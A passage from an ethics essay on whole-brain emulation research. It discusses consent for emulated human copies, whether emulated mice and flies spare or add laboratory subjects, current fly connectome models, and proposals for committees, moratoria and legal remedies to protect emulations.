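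Suppose the man in the flat signs a form at five to twelve, agreeing that the team may make the copy, damage it and delete it. If the copy objects at six, the form doesn't bind him, because he may withdraw like any other participant. The lesion may also leave him unable to object in words. Before noon, the team should agree with the man on a signal that doesn't depend on speech, such as pressing a button. If the copy can no longer use it reliably, the team should stop and repair the lesion rather than treat his silence as agreement.

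The man who signs also cannot easily learn what he is agreeing to. If he volunteers twenty times, he will remember signing each time but none of the deletions, because every copy who reached six o'clock was deleted. To make an informed choice, he would need to see recordings of earlier copies in their last half-hour, including any who begged to continue.

Prior consent carries the most weight if the copy still agrees at the end. He may share Parfit's view, know that the man in the flat is well, and say at ten to six that he is content to stop. Hospitals let competent adults refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for religious reasons their doctors don't share, and a board might similarly respect the copy's beliefs about his own survival. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors only withhold treatment, while the team would end the copy's existence. The team could reduce that difference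 by repairing the lesion first and leaving the final decision to him. It would then have to keep him running if he said no, so it should set aside the money before making the copy.

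## Do animal emulations spare laboratory animals or add new subjects?

An emulated mouse can't agree to be injured or deleted, so experimenting on it has to be justified by the benefits to others. The benefit people most often claim is that it replaces live mice. IEET's summary of Sandberg's talk calls a perfect software copy of an animal "the ideal lab animal", and the Harvard Political Review reports the argument that scientists could study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. That would be a large gain for animals if the copies feel nothing, but if they can suffer, an experiment that used to hurt dozens of animals could hurt thousands.

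### What exists so far

The best-known brain models are of flies. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes the Berkeley model, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The team made each connection's strength proportional to its number of contacts, using one constant found by trial and error. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the neurons that control feeding. The Asimov Press essay *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that this activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well.

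In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu is now head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. It released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards some banana, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that runs every 15 milliseconds:

1. Virtual sugar or dust touches the fly's body and activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model.
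2. The software calculates how that activity spreads through the brain.
3. It reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Ready-made controllers, which the engineers took from earlier work and which imitate the movements of real flies, move the legs. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

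A real fly has more than a thousand of these command neurons. The engineers also set by hand how strongly a taste excites the sensory neurons and how far a given command turns the body. Eon Systems acknowledges that what the virtual fly sees has little effect on what it does, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly's walking proves little about the wiring that controls it. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the group attached the wiring of a nematode worm, about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly body and trained the combination until it walked. A worm has no legs, so the walking must have come from the training. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network might produce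 a walking fly if it were connected to the body the way Eon did it. Shiu agreed that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

A better map followed in September 2026, when Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the wiring of a male fly in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to Januszewski and Jain's *A connectomics milestone* (2026). It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so modellers can trace signals further towards the muscles. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

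Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes a project in which the model plays the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine cells. In a living fly, cells of that type help signal punishment, so this demonstration is the closest so far to hurting a virtual animal on purpose. Other people had the virtual fly trade cryptocurrency or swing at blocks in the game Beat Saber, and at least one observer worried that they were torturing it.

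The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault answers that worry in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), writing that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber model, for example, had learned a single song and made little use of visual input. In other projects, programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the wiring, and the controller produced most of the behavior. Like any wiring diagram, the map also omits the strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of the cells, among other details.

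These gaps are good evidence that nobody has uploaded a fly. They are weaker evidence that the models are not conscious, because no one knows which of the missing parts a fly needs in order to feel. Still, no model has shown anything like the behaviour Birch asks for, such as tending a wound, without its programmers arranging it. The value of using the fly's real wiring is also in doubt. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports one preprint in which networks with that wiring beat scrambled versions at two artificial tasks, and another study that found no consistent advantage.

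A mouse brain is far harder to emulate than a fly's because it has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many. The detailed models that Asimov Press describes cover only pieces of it, such as a 50,000-neuron column of the visual cortex, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping the whole mouse brain could take up to 17 years and would cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion to pay people to correct the tracing. The Asimov Press essay now estimates about $100 million and five years. The estimate is lower because researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size and use cheaper light microscopes, mark each neuron with its own colour, and leave more of the correction to software.

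That money would buy only the map. According to the essay, an emulation also needs hormones, some cells other than neurons, accurate activity, and connections that change with experience, and no existing model has all of them. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, which is sooner than anyone is likely to have the map.

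### How many animals could emulations replace?

Great Britain recorded 2.54 million procedures on living animals in 2025, the fewest in any year under its 1986 Act, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). Nearly half consisted of breeding genetically altered animals. The other 1.32 million were experiments, more than half of them on mice.

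The latest European Union figures are for 2023 and come from the European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals* (2026). The European Animal Research Association's *The 2023 EU figures on the number of animals used in research* reports a total of 6.42 million animals in the 27 member states, 8.2 per cent fewer than in 2022. With Norway included, laboratories used 7.97 million animals that year that had not been used before. The United States has no comparable total because the Animal Welfare Act excludes most laboratory mice and rats.

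Brain emulations could replace only some of these animals. An emulated brain can't show whether a drug damages the liver or shrinks a tumour, and it can't be infected with bird flu. In Britain, 91 per cent of experiments on birds were applied research, mostly on animal diseases, and about two-thirds of those on rats tested the safety or effectiveness of drugs and other substances. The best candidates for replacement are in basic research, which made up 54 per cent of British experiments, or about 710,000. The nervous system was one of its three largest fields, alongside the immune system and cancer. Science|Business' *Animal use has decreased in all regulatory testing areas* describes the same three fields as the main ones in European basic research. Replacing some of these experiments would also spare animals that laboratories breed to supply them.

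The US government already wants to use fewer animals. In December 2022 Congress changed the law on drug approval so that companies no longer have to test a drug on animals before trying it on people. The law now lists computer modelling among the acceptable kinds of test. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration said it wanted animal studies to become the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years. That summer, NIH announced it would stop inviting grant applications for research that uses only animals.

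The European directive on animal research sets a final goal of fully replacing experiments on live animals as soon as science allows. In 2023 the European Commission promised a road map for ending animal tests of chemicals. The campaign coalition ECEAE complains that laboratories still do not consistently use the non-animal methods that regulators have validated.

Britain's strategy *Replacing animals in science*, published in November 2025, aims to end the use of mice to measure the strength of botox by 2027 and to cut some drug studies on dogs and monkeys by 2030. The Home Office's *Animal Experiments* (2026) records that in March 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked how the licences the government was granting fitted its commitment to phase out animal testing. The minister replied that the figures would follow. According to the figures published in July, experiments on dogs had risen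 by 9 per cent in a year and those on primates by 15 per cent, although the overall total had fallen.

None of these policies addresses whether a computer model could suffer. If a laboratory replaced 1,000 mice with 10,000 emulated ones, Britain's annual count would fall by 1,000 and would not include the emulations. A policy that rewards laboratories for lowering the official count would therefore encourage this replacement whether or not it reduced suffering.

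### Accurate enough to replace, accurate enough to suffer

Russell and Burch's definition of replacement requires insentient material. The better an emulation becomes, the more doubtful it is that it qualifies.

Suppose a company wants to test a painkiller on an emulated mouse. The first version lacks the circuits that handle pain, so nobody need worry that it suffers, but it can't show whether the drug works. The company improves it until, after a simulated cut, the emulated mouse guards its paw, stops exploring and eats less. It also learns to choose the drinking tube that contains the painkiller, and stops choosing it once the cut has healed. The results are now useful because the emulation responds as a live mouse would, and from the same internal causes. But scientists regard the same behaviour in a live mouse as some of the best evidence that the animal feels pain.

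The difficulty also affects evidence that an emulation feels nothing. Sandberg's principle treats an emulated animal like the original unless there is evidence against doing so. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, his simplest example of such evidence was electrical activity that did not look like the real animal's. That would be reassuring, but it would also show that the emulation was a poor substitute for the animal. A company that defends its experiment by saying the model is too crude to feel pain should expect a reviewer to ask why the model can be trusted to test a painkiller.

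Someone who thinks that only living tissue can feel will see no problem here, since on that view even a perfect emulation feels nothing. For everyone else, the problem is narrower than it looks, because a model can be accurate about one thing without copying a whole brain. A laboratory that wants to know whether a drug makes hippocampal cells fire abnormally can emulate a small slice of hippocampus. Even if the emulation is highly accurate, there is little reason to fear that it suffers, just as few people worry about a slice of mouse brain in a dish.

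Prediction doesn't always require emulation, either. A statistical model trained on thousands of past drug trials might forecast which compounds will cause seizures without copying the workings of any brain. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, this would be a simulation of the result. The model will probably fail for drugs unlike any in its records, which are the cases where researchers most need an emulation. A committee can still ask researchers to use the smallest and least brain-like model sufficient to answer the question, and allow a whole emulated mouse only when neither the slice nor the statistical model is enough.

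### When would an emulation repay the animals it cost?

Scientists can't replace animal tests with simulations until they have accurate simulations, and Sandberg says developing those will probably require tests on animals, Gizmodo reports. He expects emulation work to begin with creatures whose nervous systems are well understood, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and then move on to vertebrates such as mice, according to Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

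Emulating a mouse would kill many mice besides the one scanned. Some scans would fail. Researchers would need recordings from live mice to set the connection strengths that a scan doesn't show, and more mice to check the finished emulation. A drug that worked in a new way might require another round of checks. Each emulation would also represent only one sex, age and strain, so a useful collection would require many scans.

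An example with invented numbers shows what has to happen for this cost to be worth paying. Let B be the number of animals used to build the emulation and S the number it spares each year. Let N be the number of runs each year, p the probability that the emulation is sentient, and h the harm of one run if it is, measured as a fraction of the harm to one laboratory animal. The number of years until the project has repaid its cost is then

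T = B / (S − N × p × h)

Suppose that building an animal emulation uses 10,000 laboratory animals, that the emulation then spares 5,000 animals a year, and that laboratories run it 50,000 times a year. Suppose also that it has a 20 per cent chance of being sentient and that, if it is, each run does a tenth of the harm done to a live animal. The expected harm is then 50,000 × 0.2 × 0.1, equivalent to harming 1,000 animals a year. The net saving is 4,000 animals a year, so it takes two and a half years to offset the 10,000 used to build the emulation.

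The answer changes quickly as the runs become more harmful.

| Harm of one run, if the emulation is sentient | Expected harm a year, in animals | Net saving a year | Years to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,000 | 2 |
| A tenth of a live animal's | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| A quarter | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Two-fifths | 4,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Half | 5,000 | 0 | Never |
| The same as a live animal's | 10,000 | −5,000 | Never |

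At full harm, the project never offsets the harm it causes, and each further year adds the equivalent of another 5,000 animals. The number of runs matters as much as the harm per run. If the emulation were so popular that laboratories ran it 250,000 times a year, even a tenth of the harm per run would offset the entire benefit of sparing animals. Since an extra run costs almost nothing, this seems a likely way for such a project to go wrong.

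The expected figures also average two very different outcomes. Every run uses much the same software, so either nearly all the runs feel something or none do. In the version with full harm, there is an 80 per cent chance that the project spares 5,000 animals a year without harming anyone, and a 20 per cent chance that 50,000 emulated mice a year suffer as much as the live ones would have, a net harm equivalent to 45,000 animals. Someone especially anxious to avoid the worst outcome could reasonably reject the project even if the average were slightly positive.

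The most doubtful number is S, the number of animals spared. Asimov Press suggests that researchers could run some experiments digitally before performing them in living bodies. That spares animals if the digital run eliminates bad drugs that would otherwise have gone to live tests. But if a digital search finds forty promising compounds where the laboratory used to find four, the laboratory may order more live tests than before. The committee should count an animal as spared only if the laboratory cancels a live experiment it would otherwise have run, and should compare the predicted number with the actual number after a year or two.

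### Virtual painkillers and severity limits

Judging by the table, one solution is to lower the harm of each run. Sandberg proposes doing this through refinement. He told Live Science that researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave pain systems out of the simulation, and he told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could be "way better than real painkillers".

His optimism has a sound basis. Morphine relieves a live mouse's pain, but it also slows the mouse's breathing and gut, and it wears off. A virtual painkiller could set to zero the signals that run from an injured paw to the brain. It would act at once, last as long as the run, and affect nothing else directly. The team could also check the software's records for any signals that got through.

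But blocking signals from the body doesn't remove every kind of suffering. An emulated mouse with no pain in its paw could still be frightened, nauseous, lonely or bored. Ars Technica points out that the proposal works only if pain is the sole source of an animal's suffering. Researchers would also need to reduce suffering through ordinary good housing, including a simulated cage worth living in. Gizmodo reports that researchers might find their virtual environments too boring and have to improve them.

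Leaving out the pain systems altogether is hard because brains have no single pain centre. Several of the regions that make pain unpleasant also help with attention, learning and choice. After damage to one of them, some patients say that they still feel pain but no longer mind it, and they may also fail to protect themselves. Removing the same region from an emulated mouse might end its distress, but it might also make the mouse explore, learn and take risks differently from any real mouse. The altered mouse's behaviour would also be a poorer guide to how it felt, because scientists have no living mice with the same alteration for comparison.

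The bigger problem is that some experiments need the distress. In one widely used test for antidepressants, researchers drop a mouse into a cylinder of water that it can't climb out of, and time how long it struggles before it gives up and floats. Many antidepressants make mice struggle for longer. If researchers remove an emulated mouse's fear of drowning, the mouse may float from the start, whatever drug it has had.

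| Study | Effect of removing pain and distress | A refinement that might still work |
|---|---|---|
| Vision or movement | Usually little | Remove pain signals, and give the mouse a decent simulated cage |
| Seizures caused by a drug | Small, although stress can affect seizures | Stop at the first abnormal burst of activity |
| Recovery from a brain injury | Moderate, because pain changes sleep, appetite and use of a limb | Give the same relief that a live mouse would get |
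| A new painkiller | Leaves nothing to measure | Use a very brief stimulus and then pause |
| Stress and fear | Removes what the team wants to study | Limit how severe the stress is and how long it lasts |
| Depression | Removes what the drug is meant to treat | Set a strict limit on severity, and use fewer runs |

Researchers could learn a lot about painkillers from briefly stimulating an emulation. A live mouse on a hot plate has to stay there until it licks a paw or jumps, which may take many seconds, because the researcher can only observe its behaviour. With an emulation, the team could apply half a second of simulated heat, record whether the signal reaches the brain regions that respond to pain, and pause the run. Fifty thousand such runs would add up to about seven hours of possible pain. Brief stimuli wouldn't help in studies of chronic pain or depression, which take days or weeks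 to develop. Researchers would be most tempted to replace live animals with emulations in those studies, which would also be the hardest to refine.

Severity limits would cap the distress allowed in experiments that require some. British and European rules already grade procedures by severity. In 2025 British laboratories rated 1 per cent of their experiments, about 13,000, as severe. A committee could give an emulated procedure the same grade it would have in the live animal. According to IEET, Sandberg suggests that an experiment too painful to do on a biological animal may also be too painful to do on its emulation.

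The ceiling on severity should be the same for experiments on emulated animals as for those on live ones, though not everybody will agree. If a laboratory has permission to do a severe experiment on 200 live rats, a committee should welcome a move to 200 emulated ones, which might not suffer. But if the committee would never allow the experiment on live rats, emulating them spares no animals and only adds subjects. Without a shared ceiling, laboratories might use emulations to revive experiments that earlier committees had stopped for being too cruel. Within that ceiling, a committee can prefer emulations for the worst experiments it permits.

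### Suffering in emulations that don't work yet

All these refinements assume that the team knows what the emulation would feel. The team is least likely to know this about early versions, which nobody intends to experiment on because they don't work properly.

The comparison between the first conscious machines and impaired infants comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has called for a moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering. In the 2003 passage that Gizmodo quotes, he imagines someone asking for money to engineer human infants with cognitive and emotional deficits, and arguing that science urgently needs to study how such children develop. Any ethics committee should be appalled, but he thinks today's committees don't see that conscious machines could raise the same problem.

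Metzinger's comparison with infants shows that building minds by trial and error means producing faulty ones first, which would be an outrage if they could feel it. This holds even if the faulty minds are unlikely to be conscious. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone agrees that infants are conscious, while a half-finished emulation may not be. Metzinger was also writing about conscious machines in general, and an emulation at least starts from the design of a brain that works.

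An emulation with faults could suffer more than its original. In a healthy brain, many connections suppress pain signals. If the software misses some of them, the emulated mouse could be in constant pain without an injury. In people, a stroke in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, sometimes causes burning pain in healthy skin. If the scan also lost connections that control movement, the emulated mouse couldn't squeal or limp, and a technician might notice the motor fault but not the pain.

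There could be a great many faulty versions. A team with millions of unknown connection strengths will try many settings, keep the one that behaves most like a mouse and discard the rest. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on whole brain emulation, lists discarding imperfect emulations in this way among the field's ethical problems. The break-even example leaves out these runs. If the team needed a million of them, each with the same 20 per cent chance of sentience and a tenth of a live animal's harm, they would add the equivalent of 20,000 animals to the original 10,000. The project would then take seven and a half years to break even instead of two and a half.

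That is probably too pessimistic for most failures. Many wrong settings will make the emulation fall silent or go into something like a continuous seizure. Sandberg told Ars Technica that the counterpart of an epileptic seizure might suggest that there was probably no consciousness, but added that this was "getting closer to something that might be worrisome". A team should be most concerned about nearly correct emulations, which work well enough to feel something but have faults that make the feeling bad.

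A team can reduce the risk by doing the work in stages. It could adjust small pieces of the emulated brain separately, and join them only when each matches recordings from live tissue. It could keep the pain signals off until everything else works, then switch them on only for studies that need them. It could end each trial run after a second or two, and compare the recorded activity with that of live mice in pain before allowing a longer run. The comparison would not detect distress that looked unlike anything researchers had recorded in a living brain, and they should most expect such distress in a badly copied brain.

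## Who should review and police these experiments?

Limits on distress and rights of refusal offer little protection unless someone outside the research team can enforce them, and nobody has that job for emulations. Most proposals for fixing this concern artificial minds in general. Some borrow from the animal-research rules, others borrow from review boards, and the strictest would ban the research for decades.

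### What the proposals borrow

Bostrom leaves the practical details of his Three Rs for digital research subjects to later work. Britain's separate animal-research licences for the project, the researcher and the establishment would transfer fairly well to emulations, because an inspector could stop a study by withdrawing any of the three. The establishment licence would have to cover the computers that store and run the emulation, since a laboratory in Leeds might rent servers in Iceland.

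In a 2019 essay that Big Think republished, the philosophers John Basl and Eric Schwitzgebel propose new committees for advanced AI research, made up of AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and interested community members. They model these on animal-care committees and the committees that oversee stem-cell research. The stem-cell committees are an encouraging precedent because many American universities set them up after the National Academies recommended them in 2005, though no federal law required it.

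Basl and Schwitzgebel are mainly concerned with artificial minds about as sophisticated as a mouse or a dog, because a more humanlike one could complain and start a discussion of its rights. An emulated person could do that only if their host let them talk to somebody outside. A committee that reviewed human emulations would therefore need a way to talk to them privately, and one that reviewed emulated mice would need a member who knows how mice behave.

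In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) ask organisations to commit publicly to five principles, which funders could also impose. Before an experiment, an organisation should ask whether the system's rights would be more like a human's or an animal's, whether it can consent, and whether a simpler system would do. It should proceed in stages, let independent experts audit its tests for consciousness, and consult outsiders before going further. If it finds it has accidentally built a conscious system, it should generally pause the work.

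It is easier to decide whether human or animal rights apply to most emulations than to a new kind of AI, since the laboratory knows whose brain it scanned. Another of Butlin and Lappas's principles allows an organisation to develop conscious systems only if this will contribute significantly to preventing their mistreatment or to understanding the benefits and risks of their consciousness. The epilepsy study would mainly benefit human patients, so this principle would rule it out for now, even if the emulated woman consented and the dose were harmless. The company might reply that the study would also teach it how emulations suffer. Butlin and Lappas allow work with several benefits, but they warn that the other benefits can distract people from the risk of harm.

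*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (Wolfson, 2026) points out that a laboratory can't know whether a system is able to consent without testing it for consciousness, but the most revealing tests, such as cutting off all its input, may hurt it and so require its consent. Wolfson proposes that ethics committees sort systems into three tiers by their behaviour, an approach that draws on Talmudic law, which had to settle practical cases about beings of uncertain status. A system that shows no sign of experience would count as equipment. One that shows distress or preferences would get protections that depend on its abilities, and an advocate to help it decide or decide for it. If consciousness is established or strongly presumed, the human-subjects rules would apply with some changes. The team would have to suspend the research whenever new signs of consciousness appeared.

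These tiers, like Birch's condition for emulated animals, would miss an emulation with no simulated body to express its pain. Wolfson accepts this limitation, but keeps a person with locked-in syndrome in the top tier because that person's status is already known. Sandberg's principle would extend this exception to emulations. Wolfson's scheme also reduces outside protection as a system's abilities increase, which would be a mistake for an emulated adult, who can reason as well as any committee member but depends entirely on her host.

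An organisation could also adopt some review board practices without giving anyone a veto. It could monitor subjects for distress, explain any deception to them afterwards, and let them refuse certain kinds of experiment. These steps are easy enough to start early. But an emulated person needs a right to refuse any experiment, and explaining a deception afterwards is useless if the team has already reset the copy to its state before the experiment.

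### Banning the research for a time

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk increasing the world's suffering without very good reasons. The harm could be vast and irreversible, and nobody can calculate the risk because there is no good theory of consciousness or of what suffering would be in a machine. He wants research on these questions to continue during the ban, which could be ended early, extended or narrowed depending on the results.

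Part of that research looks for conditions a system must meet to be able to suffer. According to Metzinger, one is a conscious model of oneself, since a being has to experience suffering as its own. Designers of a new AI system might be able to leave out such a model. An emulation team could not leave it out and still faithfully copy a brain that had one, so emulations would probably be among the last projects to benefit from a narrower ban.

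Butlin and Lappas oppose Metzinger's proposed moratorium. They argue that research on consciousness could teach developers how to avoid creating it, and that conscious systems may appear by accident whether or not anyone studies the subject. The second argument is weaker for emulations, because scanning and modeling an entire mouse brain has to be done deliberately. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case, as he formulated it, rests on a category error. Metzinger concedes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might produce the first instance of it.

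A ban could also prolong experiments on live mice. It would still need reviewers to decide, for example, whether researchers who build a more detailed fly model knowingly risk making it conscious.

| Proposal | Who reviews | Powers | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Left open; on the British model, inspectors and a welfare body at each establishment | On the British model, refusing or withdrawing a licence | Research on digital beings that may have moral status |
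| Basl and Schwitzgebel | AI designers, consciousness scientists, ethicists and community members | Judging whether the benefits justify the risks | New forms of advanced AI design |
| Butlin and Lappas | The organisation, with outside experts and auditors | Voluntary commitments, unless a funder requires them | Work that might produce a conscious system, even by accident |
| Wolfson | Ethics committees, with advocates for systems that need them | Setting protections and suspending research | Behaviour that suggests experience |
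| Metzinger | Nobody would approve the banned research | A worldwide ban, open to revision | Research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it |

### How well do existing overseers work?

Chomanski objects that if scientists can't be relied on to put an emulation's interests before their own, neither can the officials who license them under such schemes. Officials may also know too little, or give way to whichever interest group is best organised. He points to child protection, where several studies found that official investigations had no effect on children's well-being, even though children usually have parents who love them. He considers letting citizens challenge the officials' decisions, but doubts voters would take the trouble to find out how emulations were faring.

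His evidence on review boards includes a literature survey by Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*. It covers 198 studies of ethics review, none of them a controlled trial. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none of these defined either in a measurable way. Most of the studies examined matters such as procedure, membership and delay, and only seven examined the research participants. The 2008 paper *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* had already warned that countries might be spending money on reviews that protect nobody.

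The newer evidence is no better. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the federal government oversees about 2,300 boards but inspects few of them. OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, inspecting every board once would take roughly six centuries. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) averaged 133 inspections a year. Neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people.

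The government's advisory committee on human research, SACHRP (2023), admitted that inspections, accreditation and training are only proxies for effectiveness, and that inspectors tend to concentrate on what is easy to measure, such as whether enough members attended a meeting. According to GAO, the agencies have since consulted experts but adopted no new measure of effectiveness, and in December 2025 OHRP blamed staff cuts for slow progress on related reforms. In *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, a 2026 survey, 51 per cent of committee members and 45 per cent of researchers called their committees very effective. These ratings are the opinions of people involved in the review process, so they provide little evidence about what happened to participants.

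Chomanski is right that the evidence on whether review boards work is poor, but that doesn't show that they fail. A board today would probably reject the Tuskegee study, though it is hard to separate the boards' influence from that of journalists, courts and changed attitudes. Emulation research could provide the missing test, because software can record how long every copy spends in distress. A regulator could randomly assign similar protocols to two kinds of committee and compare the hours of distress recorded under each.

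Chomanski cites articles from 2001 and 2005 arguing that the Animal Welfare Act is under-enforced, and a 2018 work arguing that it harms animals. A more recent case partly supports him. Inspectors recorded dozens of violations at a beagle-breeding facility in Virginia before the Justice Department sued its owner in 2022. About 4,000 dogs then went to new homes, and the company pleaded guilty in 2024. Enforcement worked, but only after many dogs had suffered or died, and emulations in a laboratory could experience centuries during a delay of months.

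Animal-care committees are inconsistent too. In 2001 the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog compared two committees' independent reviews of each of 150 protocols and found that the committees agreed no more than chance would predict. For the most severe experiments on emulations, a regulator could require approval from two committees, so that one lenient committee could not approve an experiment alone.

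### Protection that emulations could buy

Chomanski would prefer to make protecting emulations profitable. An emulated woman who earns a living as a translator, for example, could pay an agency to protect her and switch to a competitor if it did the job badly. Agencies would also have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, who would be potential customers. In a second version, emulations could choose their citizenship, and governments would compete to protect them in return for taxes.

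Independent review boards, which don't belong to the institutions doing the research, already compete for researchers' business in something like a market in protection. GAO reports that they reviewed 25 per cent of research on certain experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021. The number of these boards fell over that period, largely because of mergers, so competition can shrink even as their share of reviews grows.

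Having several review boards to choose from can also help companies whose studies should be rejected. SACHRP's history of the subject includes an undercover investigation that GAO reported in 2009. The investigators invented a company and a gel for surgeons to pour into patients' abdomens, then submitted a study of the gel to three independent boards. Two rejected the study and one approved it. A real company that needed only one approval could have gone ahead.

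In that market the researcher pays the reviewer. Chomanski's agencies would work for the emulation, which is an advantage if she has money. A copy that a laboratory has just started has none. Emulations with jobs might not have much either, because employers could make more copies until wages fell close to the cost of running them. Chomanski suggests that if an emulation is the same person as her original, the original could sign a contract with an agency before the scan. Even if they are different people, the original could leave money in trust for the emulation, as parents do for children. The law could also make the laboratory pay while the emulation chose the agency, just as legal aid can pay for a lawyer the defendant has chosen.

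An agency would still need access to the host's computer to check on its client, and the host could refuse or show it a false record. The agency would need a legal right to inspect the system and a court willing to enforce it. Chomanski's market would therefore rely on some of the officials he distrusts, though an emulation that could choose among agencies would depend less on any one of them.

Choice of jurisdiction has a similar weakness, because it helps emulations only if they can leave, while a laboratory can move their files whenever it likes. Wolfson warns that companies may do this research wherever protections are weakest. Shipping has long had this problem, because shipowners can register vessels in countries with lax rules and the crew have no say in the choice. A country that wanted to protect emulations would have to forbid hosts from exporting them without their consent.

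### Suing on behalf of a mouse

Chomanski admits that his market solution will probably not work for emulated animals, because a mouse can't compare agencies, sign a contract or apply for citizenship. He suggests allowing other people to sue on behalf of mistreated emulations and keep some of the damages. People would then profit from exposing cruel laboratories, and the threat of a lawsuit might make other laboratories behave better.

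The American False Claims Act uses a similar incentive. A person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. Legislators would have to create a comparable right to sue on behalf of emulated animals, since American courts have generally not let people sue in an animal's name unless a statute allows it.

The damages would have to be very large to deter anyone. Suppose a laboratory saves an amount G by breaking the rules, has a probability q of losing a lawsuit, and would then pay damages D. On average, breaking the rules costs more than it saves only if

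q × D > G

If one violation in a hundred leads to a successful lawsuit, damages must be more than a hundred times what the laboratory saved in order to deter violations. Successful lawsuits would probably be rare, because an emulated mouse can't seek legal help and the evidence is on the laboratory's own computer. Requiring hosts to keep complete logs, and protecting employees who reveal them, would make successful lawsuits more likely.

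Chomanski recognizes that bounty hunters would profit from abuse, and suggests that liability insurers could limit this problem. An insurer that had to pay for every mistreated mouse would want to inspect the logs before selling a policy. But insurance also spares the laboratory from paying damages itself, so it deters cruelty only if insurers charge bad laboratories more or refuse to cover them.

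### Who would speak for the emulation?

Review boards already have lay members who are supposed to bring an outside view. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies of who sits on the boards and what they know. Lay members seldom saw themselves as advocates for vulnerable participants. Most concentrated on the consent form and relied heavily on the scientists' views about the rest of the study. Scientists often dominated the discussion. Members of separate community advisory boards were more confident because they saw themselves as experts on their own communities.

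A lay member on an emulation committee would probably defer even more, because so few people understand the technology. Tumilty and colleagues report that boards also lack knowledge of complex fields such as neuroscience and data science, but that outside experts helped when boards consulted them. The committee would therefore need a specialist to explain the software and a separate advocate whose only job was to represent the subject.

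An emulated adult can usually speak for herself, so her advocate would mainly need to make sure the committee heard her. Tumilty and colleagues quote international guidelines under which review boards should ideally include former research participants. An emulation who had been through earlier trials would qualify, and she would know things that no biological person could, such as how it feels to wake up as a copy. She should run on a host other than the laboratory's, so that the laboratory could not punish her for her vote.

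If the emulated woman is too confused to decide, a sister or friend outside the laboratory would be a more independent representative than a copy of her from before the damage. The copy shares her values, but won't feel the consequences and may want the study to succeed for reasons of her own. If both run on the laboratory's computer, the copy is also open to the same pressure as the woman. The copy could instead serve as a witness to what the woman used to want.

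An emulated mouse needs an advocate who knows how living mice show distress, helped by an engineer who can read the software's records. The advocate should be able to pause any run immediately, because a committee can easily outvote one member and a pause does the mouse little harm. The full committee could then decide whether to resume the run. The advocate's salary should come from a fund that all emulation laboratories pay into, so that no laboratory could remove a troublesome advocate by cutting off the money.

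### Copies on private computers

Committees have power over researchers who need something from the authorities. According to SACHRP, the FDA can disqualify investigators and boards from the research it regulates, and OHRP can suspend the assurance an institution needs for federally funded studies. The FDA could also refuse data from emulation trials that no committee had approved. The company running the epilepsy study would have a strong reason to comply because it needs the FDA's approval to sell its drug, but someone running a stolen emulation at home would have no such reason.

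Chomanski argues in a footnote that secret laboratories would be a problem for any system, that emulation would need large resources and many staff, some of whom might talk, and that protection agencies might find hidden laboratories by monitoring energy use. This is plausible for the first emulation, but running a stolen copy takes only one person and enough computing power. If a mouse brain has a few hundred billion connections and the file needs ten bytes for each, the emulation takes up a few terabytes and fits on an external hard drive.

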